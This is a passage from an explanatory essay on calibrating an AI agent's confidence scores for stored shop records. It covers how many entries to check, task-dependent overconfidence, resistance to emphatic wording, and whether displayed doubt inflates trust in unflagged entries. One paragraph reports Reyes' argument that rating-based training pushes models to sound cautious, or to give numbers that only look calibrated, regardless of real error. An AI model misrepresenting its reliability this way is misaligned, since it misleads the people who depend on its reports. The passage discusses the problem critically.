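The agent's confidence has to distinguish correct entries from wrong ones, and she needs to check enough entries to rule out luck. If the tags in the example were unrelated to the errors, a group of 40 would still contain 16 or more of the 31 errors about one time in eleven. She would need about 300 checked entries to detect a difference between error rates of 25% and 40% with reasonable certainty.

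The checks also have to come from similar tasks, because an agent's bias can vary with the kind of task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study, found that commercial models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A correction based on the easiest questions could therefore raise confidence on hard ones, where it is already too high. Likewise, the employee should not use the accuracy of names to judge addresses, or the accuracy of new entries to judge old ones.

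Finally, rewording a claim should not be enough to raise its confidence score. A developer can test this by giving the system a plain and an emphatic version of the same message, with the same source and date. If the emphatic version scores higher, a careless or dishonest writer can raise the score without adding evidence. Singh's cap on trust by source partly prevents this while still letting tentative wording lower the score. A developer can store the cap in a separate field for source trust, such as SurrealDB's.

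What the agent shows people needs the same test. If its stored confidence is 0.6 but its reply begins "I am sure", people will probably go by the wording, as they did in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. Using a fixed rule to turn the stored number into words is safer than letting the model choose them freely. The explanation should also stay short unless the extra text contains evidence the reader can check, such as the customer's original message and its date.

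### Trust that doubt hasn't earned

One argument against displaying doubt at all is that people may assume an agent that admits uncertainty is careful, and then trust whatever it doesn't flag. In the example, the 40 flagged entries could make the other 60 look checked, even though a quarter of those 60 are false. Without any tags, the employee might have stayed suspicious of the whole store.

Reyes argues that training encourages models to sound cautious whether or not they are likely to be wrong, because developers train them on people's ratings and people may prefer responses that sound suitably cautious. Expressing doubt in numbers instead of words makes it easier to audit, but Reyes notes that the same pressure could produce numbers that only look well calibrated. Reyes does not measure how much of models' hedging comes from this pressure.

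The experiments on people only partly support the objection that doubt about one answer raises trust in the others. Participants in *Engaging with AI* relied on the AI more when they saw its confidence, but more of that reliance was justified. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, an expression of doubt lowered trust in the answer that contained it, as intended. Neither result settles whether such doubt also raises trust in other answers.

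A shop could test this by giving two groups of employees the same 100 entries, 31 of them wrong. One group would see no warnings, and the other would see warnings on 40 entries chosen at random. Random warnings carry no information, so they shouldn't affect how often people accept the other 60 entries. If the second group accepted more of those 60 than the first group did, or checked fewer of them, the warnings would have increased trust in the unmarked entries without justification.
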